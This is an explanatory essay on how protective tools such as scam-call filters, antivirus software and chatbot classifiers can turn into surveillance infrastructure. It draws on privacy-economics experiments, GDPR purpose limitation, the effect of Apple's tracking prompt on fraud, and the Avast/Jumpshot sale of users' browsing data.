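# When protective AI tools become surveillance infrastructure

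## What protective tools read, and what makes surveillance infrastructure

A protective tool is software whose stated purpose is to detect or prevent harm to its user or to someone else. Examples include antivirus programs, scam filters and the systems that AI companies run over chatbot conversations. All of them need access, which here means the data a tool can read, whether or not it stores that data or sends it anywhere. Surveillance infrastructure is a standing ability to observe many people, which whoever controls it can use for new purposes without the agreement of those observed. A protective tool can later become surveillance infrastructure, and sometimes the same software is both at once.

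Scam Detection, a feature of Google's Pixel phones, listens to calls in progress and warns the user if the conversation begins to sound like fraud. Google's 2025 launch announcement, *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, gives the example of a caller who wants payment in gift cards before completing a delivery. The phone vibrates, sounds an alert and shows a warning. Older spam filters relied on evidence available before anyone spoke, such as the caller's number. But scammers fake numbers, and the frauds Google was targeting begin innocently and turn harmful partway through.

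A fake courier's call is indistinguishable from a real courier's for the first minute. A filter can detect signs of fraud only by listening to the call, so it also has to listen to calls from real couriers, the dentist's receptionist and the school.

Google narrowed this as far as the design allowed. The feature is off until the user turns it on, it never runs on calls with the user's contacts, and it beeps to alert the other party. But the other party hasn't agreed to it and can avoid it only by hanging up. Economists call it a privacy externality when one person's disclosure harms others, for example by revealing facts about them.

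The filter uses a classifier, a model that assigns content to categories, here scam or not scam. Classifiers make mistakes, and Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*, warns that this one will miss some scams. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags, while precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. When harm is rare, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have very low precision. Suppose a filter screens a million calls, of which 1,000 are scams, and catches 900 of the scams with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag 9,990 honest calls, so its precision is about 8%, and it will have processed 999,000 honest calls. If the alert only makes a phone buzz, a false alarm briefly annoys its owner, but if the alert went to the police, the same error rate would produce almost ten thousand wrongly suspected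 callers.

### Six kinds of tool

Other tools also offer protection in exchange for access to data, but the type of data differs. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's internet traffic through the provider's servers, which hides it from the local network. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence. An agent monitor reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, to catch harmful or unauthorised acts. The entries below describe common designs, but individual products differ considerably.

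| Tool | What it reads | Where the reading happens | What the provider or device keeps | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Files, running programs, often the web addresses a user visits | On the device, with some checks on the vendor's servers | Scan logs; suspicious files; sometimes browsing records | The vendor, and anyone the vendor supplies |
| VPN | The destination and timing of all traffic, plus any content that is not encrypted | The provider's servers | Anything from no logs to full connection records | The provider, and authorities if logs exist |
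| Scam filter (Google's, for calls) | Speech in calls with people outside the user's contacts | The phone | No audio or transcript, by Google's account | The user, who gets the alert |
| Message scanner | Text, images and links | The device or the service's servers | Flagged items and reports | The provider; in some systems, police or a reporting body |
| Chatbot classifier | Users' prompts and the model's replies | The AI company's servers | Flags and scores, often with the conversation | Authorised staff; authorities after a referral |
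| Agent monitor | Commands, files, messages, sometimes reasoning | Servers of the AI company or its customer | Logs of the agent's work, and alerts | Security staff at either firm |

A VPN hides a user's browsing from their internet provider but reveals it to the VPN company, and the user has to trust that company's claims about what it logs.

### Four properties an outsider can check

People who disagree about whether a tool amounts to surveillance infrastructure can at least check how much data it can access, whether it keeps that data linked to people's identities, how easily its purpose can be changed, and whether third parties can access the data.

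Breadth depends on how many people a tool covers and how much of their lives it reads. An outsider can count the users and list the permissions. Google began testing its call filter with Pixel owners in the United States in late 2024. By 2026, the filter was coming to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. In December 2026, Sharma (2026) reported in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* that Google was expanding scam detection worldwide.

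In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which captures what they say. Cheap storage and processing made mass surveillance possible, but spying was still limited by the need for a person to make sense of the recorded conversations. Language models remove that limit because they can summarise and sort conversations by the million. Many protective tools now read what people say, so they count as spying under Schneier's distinction, whatever their purpose.

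Retention means how long a provider keeps data, and in what form. A filter that processes a million calls and keeps none of them leaves no records to search. Schneier points out that once recordings exist, an investigator can search back in time, even for people nobody suspected when the recordings were made. On the same Google phone, Scam Detection keeps neither audio nor transcript, while Call Screen, which answers calls on the user's behalf, stores both on the phone. Google's *Keep your calls private* explains that users may choose to send them to Google to improve spam detection. Whether data can be tied to a person matters as much as how long it is kept. Removing names is a weak safeguard because supposedly anonymous data can be linked back to a particular person, for instance by matching a browsing history against public posts. This is called re-identification.

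A rough measure of how easily access can be put to a new purpose is how many people would have to agree to the change and how many would notice it. A change that needs new hardware or a new statute is slow and public, but most software needs only an update and perhaps a revised privacy policy. The pressure to make the change can build up later through incentive drift, a change over time in what a provider can profitably do with access it already has. Schneier gives the example of Gmail. Google used to talk about choosing advertisements by the content of people's email but later gave up the practice, and Schneier thinks this was almost certainly because the keywords were too poor to help marketers. If his guess about the motive is right, the restraint was commercial, and models that understand email better would weaken it.

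Third parties include advertisers, employers, rival firms, the police and data brokers, which are companies that sell or license data about people they don't deal with directly. Their access may be slight, as when a user reports a suspicious text and Google and the phone carriers receive the sender's details and recent messages. At the other extreme, Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) describes Chinese infrastructure that combines information from many sources and analyses it in real time for the authorities.

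All four are matters of degree, and a tool can rate high on one and low on another. Google's call filter analyzes private conversations on a great many phones but stores and shares nothing. A shared list of suspected fraudsters may hold only a few facts about each person, but keep them for years, under real names, where hundreds of companies can consult them. There is no obvious threshold at which a tool becomes infrastructure. Ease of changing the purpose probably deserves the most weight, because a company that can rewrite its software overnight can also start storing and sharing what the software reads.

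### Where the reading happens

On-device processing analyzes content on the user's own phone or computer, so the content doesn't have to leave the device. This prevents routine disclosure, because the provider has no archive of calls for a thief to steal, a court to demand or an advertising team to mine. Outside researchers can partly check that the content stays on a phone by monitoring its network traffic.

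Running the model on the phone does not stop an update from changing its purpose. The model detects whatever its maker built it to detect, and a user who signed up for scam warnings has no easy way to tell whether the next version also detects something else. Updates have already widened what Google's filter reads, though still to detect scams. Android Authority reported that Scam Detection began to cover notifications from chat apps such as WhatsApp and Signal in November 2025. Those apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but the filter reads them on the recipient's phone after they are decrypted.

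Tools that analyze content on the user's device can still send information off it. Client-side scanning, for example, checks content for prohibited material, usually before the device encrypts and sends it. In many designs, a match triggers a report to the provider or the authorities.

Processing data on a provider's servers allows larger models and comparison across users, which is useful because a fraud campaign often shows up only as a pattern across many inboxes. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out while the data travels to the server, but the provider decrypts it on arrival. After that, only the company's internal rules, its access controls and the law can prevent the data from being used for other purposes.

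In confidential computing, a provider runs large models on servers designed so that the operator cannot read the data. Google uses this approach for an optional mode of its text-message filter, Pogorelec reported in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026). The mode sends message context to Gemini models in the cloud, inside a service called Private AI Compute.

In these systems, the server's processor sets aside an isolated region, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that the machine's administrators see only scrambled data. Before a phone sends anything, the server has to prove what software it is running. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the loaded code, and the phone compares it with the fingerprints it accepts, which is called remote attestation. If it matches one, the two open an encrypted channel that ends inside the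 isolated region. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a connection of this type. According to InfoQ (2025), the system keeps inputs only as long as it needs them to answer the query, and relays run by other companies hide the user's network address. Apple uses the same approach for Private Cloud Compute, which Google Cloud now also hosts.

Attestation can give assurance that nobody has altered the environment, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. It does not show that the approved code is harmless. Google writes both the server code and the phone software that decides which fingerprints to accept, so it could approve a version with a new purpose. An outside auditor validated the system's initial design, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*, but later versions need auditors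 too. The guarantee also depends on the chips, and researchers have broken into several earlier generations of such hardware. Even so, the system is a large improvement over an ordinary server, where one employee with the right password may be able to read the data. Google would have to build and approve different code to do the same.

### Function creep and purpose limitation

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept. Koops defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each step looks like a mild extension of the last, but together the steps produce a different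 kind of system. People can fairly contest the result because they never had the chance to debate that change. By this definition, an extension that a company announces openly and the public debates seems not to count as creep, even if it is a bad idea.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects in an essay that definitions like this one treat creep as an exception. It considers the possibility of adding functions a core feature of algorithmic systems, and sees a risk whenever somebody holds data. Mark Andrejevic makes a similar argument in his book *Infoglut*. In a passage that Carrigan (2015) reproduces in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, he argues that the techniques used to find fraud and rate credit risk also serve to hunt terrorists, so repurposing is "all but irresistible".

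For tools built on general classifiers, the AI Now description seems more accurate. A model that can recognise a scam in a conversation can recognise many other things in it, and anyone granting access should consider those uses when they grant it. Tools may still differ in how dangerous they are, because if the risk comes from holding data, a tool that holds none carries less risk.

The main legal response is purpose limitation, which bars an organisation from collecting data for one purpose and using them for an incompatible one. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets out this rule and allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The same article also includes data minimisation, which restricts an organisation to the data its purpose requires, and storage limitation, which forbids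 it to keep those data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires.

The rule is meant to preserve trust by honouring people's expectations about how a company will use their data, according to the Article 29 Working Party's *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), a statement from the regulators' joint body of the time. The Working Party treats the word "specified" as important. WSGR Data Advisor's *European regulators opine on purpose limitation principle* (2013), a law firm's summary, lists "IT-security" among the generic descriptions that companies should avoid. "Keeping you safe" is presumably too generic as well.

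The rule is deliberately flexible. Under Article 6(4) of the European Union regulation, a company may use data for a new purpose with the person's consent, or under a law that meets certain conditions. Without either, the company must itself judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The factors include the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.

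Suppose a provider recorded calls for a scam filter and now wants to use them to choose advertisements. The two purposes have little connection, the callers may have discussed illness or debt, and half of them never dealt with the provider. Using the same recordings to train a better scam filter would be much more likely to be allowed. In either case, the company first decides for itself whether the new use is acceptable, and a regulator reviews that decision later, if ever.

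Some further uses need no such weighing. The GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible from the start, given safeguards. It also gives security and crime special treatment, and a recital reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* counts a company's report of a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest. Britain kept the principle after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* specifies that it covers data from sources other than the person concerned. The United States has no national privacy law this broad, and Brookings notes that few legal safeguards there limit even an employer's monitoring of staff computers.

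### Two questions for every tool

Minimisation and purpose limitation suggest asking whether a protective tool, wherever it operates, needed its access to provide protection, and what limited that access to this purpose.

Some of Google's own products catch fraudulent calls without listening to them, which helps show when its call filter needs to listen. Pogorelec reports that Android can check with a participating bank's app whether the bank placed a call, and hang up if it did not. In another feature, which Google compares to a digital handshake, a contact's phone sends a silent signal to confirm that the call is genuine. Both features work only when the supposed caller's app or phone can confirm the call. They don't catch a stranger who claims to have a parcel and asks for gift cards, and detecting that scam may require listening. This reasoning supports the filter's exclusion of calls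 from contacts.

The safeguards that limit the access to its purpose are mostly design decisions: on-device analysis, no stored audio, a setting that is off by default, and the beep. Google made each of these decisions and could reverse most of them in an update, so much depends on whether doing so would ever benefit Google.

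## What privacy economics says about the costs of access

Someone deciding whether to let a tool read their calls is trading a loss the tool might prevent against a harm the access might cause. Economists would put the two on one scale. For one user over one year, access pays if

p × L × d − f × c − q × H > 0

Here p is the chance of suffering the loss without the tool, L is the size of that loss, and d is the share of it that the tool averts. The user also gets f false alarms, and c is the burden of each one in time and worry. The last term is the risk from the access, where q is the chance that the data leak or that someone misuses them, and H is the resulting harm.

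Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose phone fraud costs 0.5% of users $2,000 each in a given year, an average loss of $10 per user. A tool that sends calls to a server prevents half of that loss, and its false alarms cost each user $1, so its benefit is $4 before any privacy cost. If a leak would do $200 of harm and q is the yearly chance of one, the tool is worth $4 − $200q. A smaller model running on the phone prevents only 40% of the loss, but its q is close to zero, so with the same false-alarm cost it is worth about $3. The server tool is worth more only if q is below 0.5%, or one user in 200 each year.

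Between 0.5% and 2%, the server tool is better than no tool but worse than the one on the phone. Its provider could truthfully claim that the product does users more good than harm, even though a safer design would help them more.

In this example the server's extra protection is worth $1 a year, so the threshold for q is $1 divided by H. Someone hiding from a violent former partner, for whom a leaked call might do $20,000 of harm, should prefer the phone unless q is below 0.005%. The risk to each call also grows the longer the provider keeps its recordings. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, a call recorded today and kept for ten years has about a 5% chance of leaking in that time.

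Fraud reports and product tests can give rough values for most of these quantities. It is harder to estimate q and H, because many leaks go undiscovered and some misuses don't exist yet.

### False alarms when scams are rare

The call filter's 8% precision in the earlier example depends as much on how rare scams are as on how good the classifier is. The table keeps the same classifier, with 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate, and changes only the share of calls that are scams.

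| Scams per million calls | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Catching more scams would hardly improve precision. At the middle rate, perfect detection would raise it only to 9%. For half of the alarms to be true, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

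Suppose a user gets 500 calls a year from strangers. At the middle rate, the filter will give them about five false alarms a year and about one true alarm every two years. If each false alarm causes 20 cents' worth of annoyance, the false alarms cost the $1 a year assumed above. But if every alarm made the user's bank freeze the account, at a cost of $20 per freeze, the false alarms would cost $100 a year to prevent an expected loss of $5.

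False alarms also reduce the benefit. A filter that detects 90% of scams may prevent only half of the losses because some people ignore its warnings, and more will probably ignore them after several false alarms. The rule counts only the user's costs, not those of an honest caller the filter marks as a fraudster.

### What people will pay or accept

One way to value q × H is to see what people give up to avoid it. For *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) ran a field experiment with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Each shopper received a Visa gift card for filling in a decoy survey about spending. One type of card held $10, and the researchers promised not to link its purchases to the shopper's name. The other type held $12, and the researchers said they would link its purchases to her name.

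Shoppers in the four main groups could all choose either card, but they had different starting points. Of those who began with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, turning down $2 for their data, while only 9.7% of those who began with the tracked card gave up $2 to become anonymous. The other two groups started with neither card and chose between them. The anonymous card was chosen by 42.2% when its description came first and 26.7% when it came second, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In a fifth group, the anonymous card was also the more valuable one, and 95.7% took it, so shoppers evidently understood what the cards did.

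If the average shopper had a settled price for her purchase history, the card she was given first would not have mattered. It did matter, so a company could cite this experiment to show that half of its customers care about privacy, or that a tenth do, depending on the default.

Economists distinguish willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give something up, from willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get it. Willingness to accept is usually higher, and the gap is unusually wide for privacy. In its review of earlier work, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) cites Acquisti and colleagues' estimates, which put the ratio between the two at 5.47 for privacy, against a typical 2.92 for other goods. *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) reports a ratio of 16 in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month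 to keep personal data private but would demand $80 to allow access to it.

People who ask for $80 to give up privacy in a survey may be refusing to sell it, since their answer doesn't commit them to anything. Marketing professor Shane Frederick suggested to one of the gift-card researchers that sellers name high prices to signal that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers name low ones because they don't accept that they should have to pay for privacy at all. If Frederick is right, neither price measures expected harm.

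Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, ran a field experiment during the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the researchers asked for friends' email addresses, a small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also randomized the order in which they displayed the wallets. This small difference in convenience affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Telling students more about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to those preferences.

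The way a sale is set up can also affect people's willingness to sell their data. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) describes experiments in which users of X, formerly Twitter, named a price for their account data, with university researchers as the buyers. Some participants were told they would get a single offer, drawn at random by a computer from ranges between $0.25 and $1.75. Others were told that many buyers had already set their maximum offers. The marketplace version could make people more willing to sell at low prices. No data changed hands, but the researchers told participants this only afterwards.

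Two experiments from 2026 looked at uncertainty about later harm. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 online participants a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one worth 35 coins that an AI system would personalise with their data (50 coins were worth a dollar). Anyone who used the AI risked having their data leaked to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more. In a comparison group, AI users instead risked a random surcharge of the same size and likelihood. Any difference between the groups would therefore reflect dislike of the leak itself, apart from the financial loss.

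When the researchers gave the odds as exactly 30%, about half of every group used the AI. When they said only that the odds were between 10% and 50%, the groups diverged. In the comparison group, 56% used the AI, compared with 42% of those whose data described their preferences and 34% of those who had to share their age, gender and income. The difference between the last two groups was too small to be statistically reliable. The vague version is closer to ordinary life, because users of real products almost never know the odds.

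Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed safety from leaks. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because participants could always choose the standard basket instead, yet those who had used the AI bid 17.7 on average. Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for transparency. But bids were similar in the surcharge group, where no data could leak, so they may reflect a wish for certainty more than a desire for privacy. The bidding scale also ran from 0 to 30, and participants who were unsure what to bid may have chosen a number near the middle.

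Cofone's experiment tested why people who say they value privacy give it up so readily. A common explanation is that they are tempted by an immediate reward when the harm is distant. Cofone's alternative is that people can't tell what will happen to their data, so they have nothing definite to weigh against the reward. In the experiment, 357 Americans were offered a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they refused. They could decide immediately or wait a week for more details about the website. One group lost $1 by waiting, another lost $1 by deciding immediately, and a control group could do either without losing money.

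People who fear temptation can be expected to pay to lock in the private option early, while those who lack information can be expected to pay to wait. Cofone found that participants valued waiting more than locking in early. Because the disclosure was designed to be harmless, this result is better evidence of why people hesitate than of how much they value privacy.

### Are the low prices real?

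Some economists conclude from the low prices that most people don't much mind giving up their data. This is a reasonable view, since choices with money at stake are usually better evidence than survey complaints, and selling data cheaply can be sensible. If the probability of harm, q, is 0.5% and the size of the harm, H, is $200, the expected harm is $1, so a shopper who accepts $2 has made a good bargain. Framing also changes how people value ordinary goods, and nobody takes that to mean they have no preferences about them. The MIT result also counts against blaming ignorance, since more information did not change what students did.

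This reply is stronger for data with obvious and limited uses, such as a person's favourite drink, than for the access people grant to protective tools. Acquisti and colleagues point out that people take no part in most of the trades in their data and often don't know about them. The choices they do make come bundled with something else, as when a pharmacy's loyalty card combines a discount with a record of purchases. A person who installs an antivirus program wants it to find viruses. An economist can't infer from the price they implicitly accepted how they would value a use that the vendor thinks of five years later. A fuller explanation of today's terms could not have described that use either, which might partly explain why information did so little at MIT.

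*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the gift-card experiment. It argues that consent, the central mechanism of the GDPR and of India's data protection law, rests on a false assumption that people make stable, informed and rational decisions about their data. The assumption does seem false for prices, but people can be unsure of a price and still be sure that they would rather not be tracked. When Apple let iPhone users refuse tracking by apps at no cost, 83% did. That figure doesn't show how strongly they objected, but it makes indifference an unlikely explanation for the low prices.

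### When one person's data reveal another

Prices can also be low for a non-psychological reason. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from people who resemble each other. Once one person sells, the platform can guess much about the others, who then have less privacy left to protect and accept a lower price for their data. This fall in price results from the privacy externality described in the previous section.

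Their simplest example has two users, and adding some numbers shows how it works. Ann and Beth are sisters with similar habits, health and finances. The platform would gain $1 from knowing everything relevant about either of them. Ann values her privacy at 50 cents and Beth values hers at $3, perhaps because she wants to hide an illness from her employer. If the sisters were unrelated, the platform would buy Ann's data and not Beth's, which would be efficient.

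Now suppose the correlation between the sisters' data is 0.95. In the model, one sister's data then reveal about 90% (0.95 squared) of what there is to know about the other. Once Ann has sold, Beth can protect only the remaining 10%, so she will accept about 10% of $3, or 29 cents. Once Beth has sold, Ann is in the same position and will accept about 5 cents. The platform pays 34 cents in all and gains $2, while the sisters lose privacy worth $3.50. Overall, the trade destroys $1.50 of value, although each sister accepted her price voluntarily. An observer who saw only the prices would conclude that Beth hardly cares about her privacy.

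The result depends on Beth valuing her privacy at more than $1. If she valued it at $1 or less, the trade would be efficient, and the externality would only shift money from the sisters to the platform. The model also assumes that the platform gets the outcome it prefers when more than one is possible. At prices of 5 and 29 cents, both sisters would refuse if each were confident that the other would refuse too, but it is hard to be that confident in a market with millions of users.

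In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues show that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Taxes set separately for each person could correct the prices but would be impractical. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer an intermediary that would remove from each user's data whatever is informative about other people before passing the rest on.

For protective tools, the effect on others can also be positive. If Ann reports a scammer's number, the filter can warn Beth, and neither of them has to pay for it. Fraud detection works partly because people's data are related, and the intermediary's filtering could remove some of those relationships. The break-even rule leaves out both the benefits and the harms to others. A full social calculation would add the losses that one user's data prevent for others and subtract the harm from what the same data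 reveal about them.

### Apple's tracking prompt and fraud complaints

The rule also treats p, the chance of a loss, as independent of data collection, but fraudsters use personal data. Someone who knows a person's bank, address and recent purchases can impersonate the bank more convincingly or open an account in that person's name. If commercial tracking supplies such facts, a protective tool that shares its data adds to the fraud it is supposed to prevent.

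*Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, a working paper by Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), tested this link using a change Apple made to iPhones on April 26, 2021. From that date, an app had to ask permission before reading the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies combine data that different apps collect about the same phone. By March 2022, only 17% of iPhone users had agreed. Android phones had no such change, which made Apple's change a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that separates people into groups somewhat as random assignment would.

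The researchers could not see which phone each fraud victim owned, so they estimated the share of iPhones in each US zip code, 46% on average, using location data from SafeGraph, a company that tracks foot traffic through people's phones. Using monthly complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, from January 2019 to June 2022, they tested whether complaints fell in zip codes with more iPhone users relative to those with fewer. They compared each zip code with its own past to control for lasting differences such as wealth, and compared zip codes within the same county and month to control for shocks that hit the whole county.

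After Apple's change, a zip code with an iPhone share 10 percentage points higher had 6.1% fewer complaints than it otherwise would have. Before the change, complaints had followed similar trends in areas with many and few iPhones. The gap opened within two months and grew. Total complaints were rising throughout, so this was a relative decline.

Broader Federal Trade Commission (FTC) records show smaller effects. The same difference in iPhone share was associated with 2.5% fewer identity theft complaints and 1.1% fewer complaints in a database of almost every type of consumer fraud. The researchers used the 1.1% decline in complaints that reported a financial loss to estimate that Apple's change prevented about $274 million in losses a year, or 4% to 5% of the $6 billion that consumers reported losing in 2021.

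The details fit the explanation. Complaints about credit reports and debt collection fell, while those about mortgages and student loans showed no clear change. Among the FTC's identity theft complaints, the fall came entirely from those that mentioned things like fraud, theft or data breaches. Financial firms with a mobile app had fewer cyber incidents after the change than firms without one. On 38 criminal forums, posts about Apple devices dropped by more than 30% relative to posts about drugs, weapons and human trafficking. Between 2020 and 2023, listed prices for mobile and financial data rose relative to those for other illegal goods, as they would if supply had shrunk. Bian and colleagues treat the evidence from criminal markets as only indicative, because much of that trade is hidden.

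They also examined a change in the opposite direction, Congress's 2017 repeal of rules that would have required internet providers to get consent before using or sharing customers' browsing histories. Complaints then rose by roughly 4% to 6% for each standard step up in an area's exposure to providers that collected a lot of data. The rules had never taken effect, so the repeal removed a restriction that providers were expecting but did not immediately change what they were allowed to do. The measure of exposure is also imperfect because it relies on app store privacy labels that Apple introduced only in 2020, and so applies later practices to an earlier period.

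The direction of the Apple result is more certain than its size. iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated, and the pandemic, with its relief payments and relief fraud, affected rich and poor areas differently. Bian and colleagues found no similar drop when they reran the analysis as if Apple's change had happened at either major round of relief payments. But controlling for local income, education, age and unemployment cut the estimate by as much as half. An earlier draft put the effect at 3.21%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and grouping the data by county gives 3.7%. The $274 million figure is based on a result significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual standard.

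Complaints are also an imperfect record of fraud. People in heavily Black and Hispanic areas complain less often after being defrauded, and when the researchers corrected for this, the effect rose slightly, to 6.9%. Displacement is harder to account for. If fraudsters turned from iPhone users to Android users, complaints would fall in one group and rise in the other, and the shift would look like a reduction in fraud. The effect was strongest where most people had iPhones, which is evidence against displacement among neighbours. But online fraudsters can move to victims in another state, and the national savings figure does not account for that.

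Even at half the size, the finding matters for protective tools. Unlike a call filter that keeps everything on the phone, a free security app that sells browsing records contributes to the trade in personal data, and some victims of the resulting fraud will be people who never installed it. As an example of how marketing data can lead directly to fraud, Bian and colleagues cite Epsilon, a large data broker that sold lists of financially vulnerable people to criminals running sweepstakes and psychic scams.

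### Why incentives drift

A provider can profit from sharing data even when the harm to users exceeds what the provider earns. Much of the expense of a protective tool comes from persuading people to install it and building the system that reads their data. After that, reusing the data costs very little, as Avast found when it sold its antivirus users' browsing records through a subsidiary, Jumpshot.

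Suppose that selling the data would earn a provider 50 cents per user each year and cause an expected $1 of harm. The sale would make people worse off overall. But if lawsuits, fines and departing customers cost the provider only 20 cents per user, or 20% of the harm, it would still make a profit of 30 cents per user, which is $30 million a year with 100 million users. A provider interested only in profit would refuse the sale only if it bore more than half of the harm. This can happen even if no employee starts out with bad intentions, because a sale can become profitable when a buyer appears or better models make old records more valuable.

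Honest providers find it hard to win customers by promising not to sell their data, because users can't check. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for bad used cars, or "lemons". Suppose users would pay $30 a year for a tool that never sells their data and $10 for one that does, but can't tell the two apart. If half of the tools are honest, a sensible buyer offers the average, $20. An honest tool that costs $25 to run then loses money, so its maker either leaves the market or starts selling data. Buyers eventually realise that only tools that sell data remain, and offer $10. Erlei and colleagues see the same failure in AI services, where providers can't charge more for protecting data if customers don't know which ones do. Apple introduced privacy labels to tell customers, but Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that some labels don't match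 what the apps do.

A provider that is honest when users sign up can also change its terms later. By then, leaving means finding a replacement, setting it up and perhaps trusting another unfamiliar provider. The gift-card experiment suggests that few users would leave. An update that turns on data sharing puts them in the position of the shoppers who started with the tracked card, and only 9.7% of those shoppers gave up $2 to switch to the anonymous one. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that the loss of privacy can reinforce itself, since people who feel they have little privacy value it less and sell more of it.

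The pressure to make money from user data is greatest on companies that offer free products, because they still have to pay for salaries and servers. Paid upgrades, another part of the company or donors can cover these costs, but if they fall short, the company already holds data it could make money from. A company that has stopped gaining users faces the same pressure, because it can grow only by earning more from each existing user.

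Several forces discourage companies from misusing data. One is reputation, which matters a lot to a company that sells safety, and people react when they learn of a leak. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants who discovered that their data had leaked raised their bids for the protective label by about 3 coins, while those who had only drawn the surcharge did not. But misuse harms a company's reputation only if it becomes public, and a quiet sale to a data broker may stay secret.

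Subscriptions discourage a company from selling user data because it loses a visible payment whenever a customer leaves. If each subscriber brings in $40 a year, selling data for 50 cents per user loses money if it drives away more than about one subscriber in 80. Losing a free user who brings in 50 cents of advertising revenue costs the company much less. Still, a subscription doesn't stop a company from selling data as well, particularly if it expects nobody to find out.

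Liability directly increases the share of the harm that the provider bears. Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to resolve the criminal case over its lists after investigators connected them to particular frauds. Most victims can't make that connection. Bian and colleagues describe data-driven fraud as a harm "that firms may not fully internalize", and their complaint records show one reason. A person with accounts at several banks may learn of a theft only when a loan they never took out appears on their credit report, and so complain to the credit bureau. About half of the complaints in the federal database concern the three big bureaus, partly because victims did not know which company lost their data.

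## Avast and Jumpshot: antivirus data sold to marketers

From 2014 to January 2020, the Czech security company Avast sold records of its users' web browsing through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. Avast had collected the records with antivirus programs and browser extensions that it advertised as protecting privacy. Regulators in the United States and the Czech Republic later penalised the company.

Antivirus vendors have a good reason to check the web addresses their users open. Many attacks start on a web page, such as a fake bank login, and software that checks the address can block the page before it loads. Browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser, can read each address as the user opens it. Because attackers constantly set up new pages, it helps to check addresses against a list on the vendor's servers, which the vendor can update within minutes. The vendor can also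 use the addresses it receives to find new malicious pages and warn other users.

This kind of protection doesn't require a browsing history. A browser can download a list of shortened fingerprints of dangerous addresses, check each page's address against the list on the device, and contact a server only if there is a match. Google's Safe Browsing service worked like this for years. Even a check on the vendor's server needs the address only briefly and doesn't depend on what the person read before.

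According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Avast's products collected the addresses of pages people visited, their search queries, and the values of cookies that other companies had placed on their computers to recognise them. Until October 2018, Avast said in its privacy policies that it collected browsing information only to find the source of malware infections. On the download page for its extensions, Avast promised that they would block "annoying tracking cookies", but the FTC alleged that the extensions themselves tracked people more extensively than ordinary cookies could.

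### What Jumpshot sold

Avast bought Jumpshot, a rival antivirus company, in 2013. Early the next year, Avast relaunched Jumpshot as an analytics company and advertised insights from more than 100 million consumers. The FTC counted over 100 Jumpshot customers, including investment companies, advertising firms, individual brands and data brokers.

The data feeds Jumpshot sold typically recorded each page a person visited, the exact time, the type of device and browser, and the city. Most feeds also included a persistent device identifier, which let a buyer combine one browser's visits to different sites into a single history. One feed paired search terms with the results people clicked, and another listed shopping events such as adding a product to a basket. The "All Clicks Feed" contained every web address clicked during a browsing session.

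Jumpshot usually limited the All Clicks Feed to one website. An investment company might buy the feed to study a business it was considering investing in. But in December 2017, Jumpshot agreed to supply the advertising group Omnicom with clicks on all websites by half of its users in six countries, including the United States and Germany. The fee in the first work order was about $2 million a year. Omnicom could match Jumpshot's identifiers with those of the data broker Neustar, and could sell products made from the data to its own customers.

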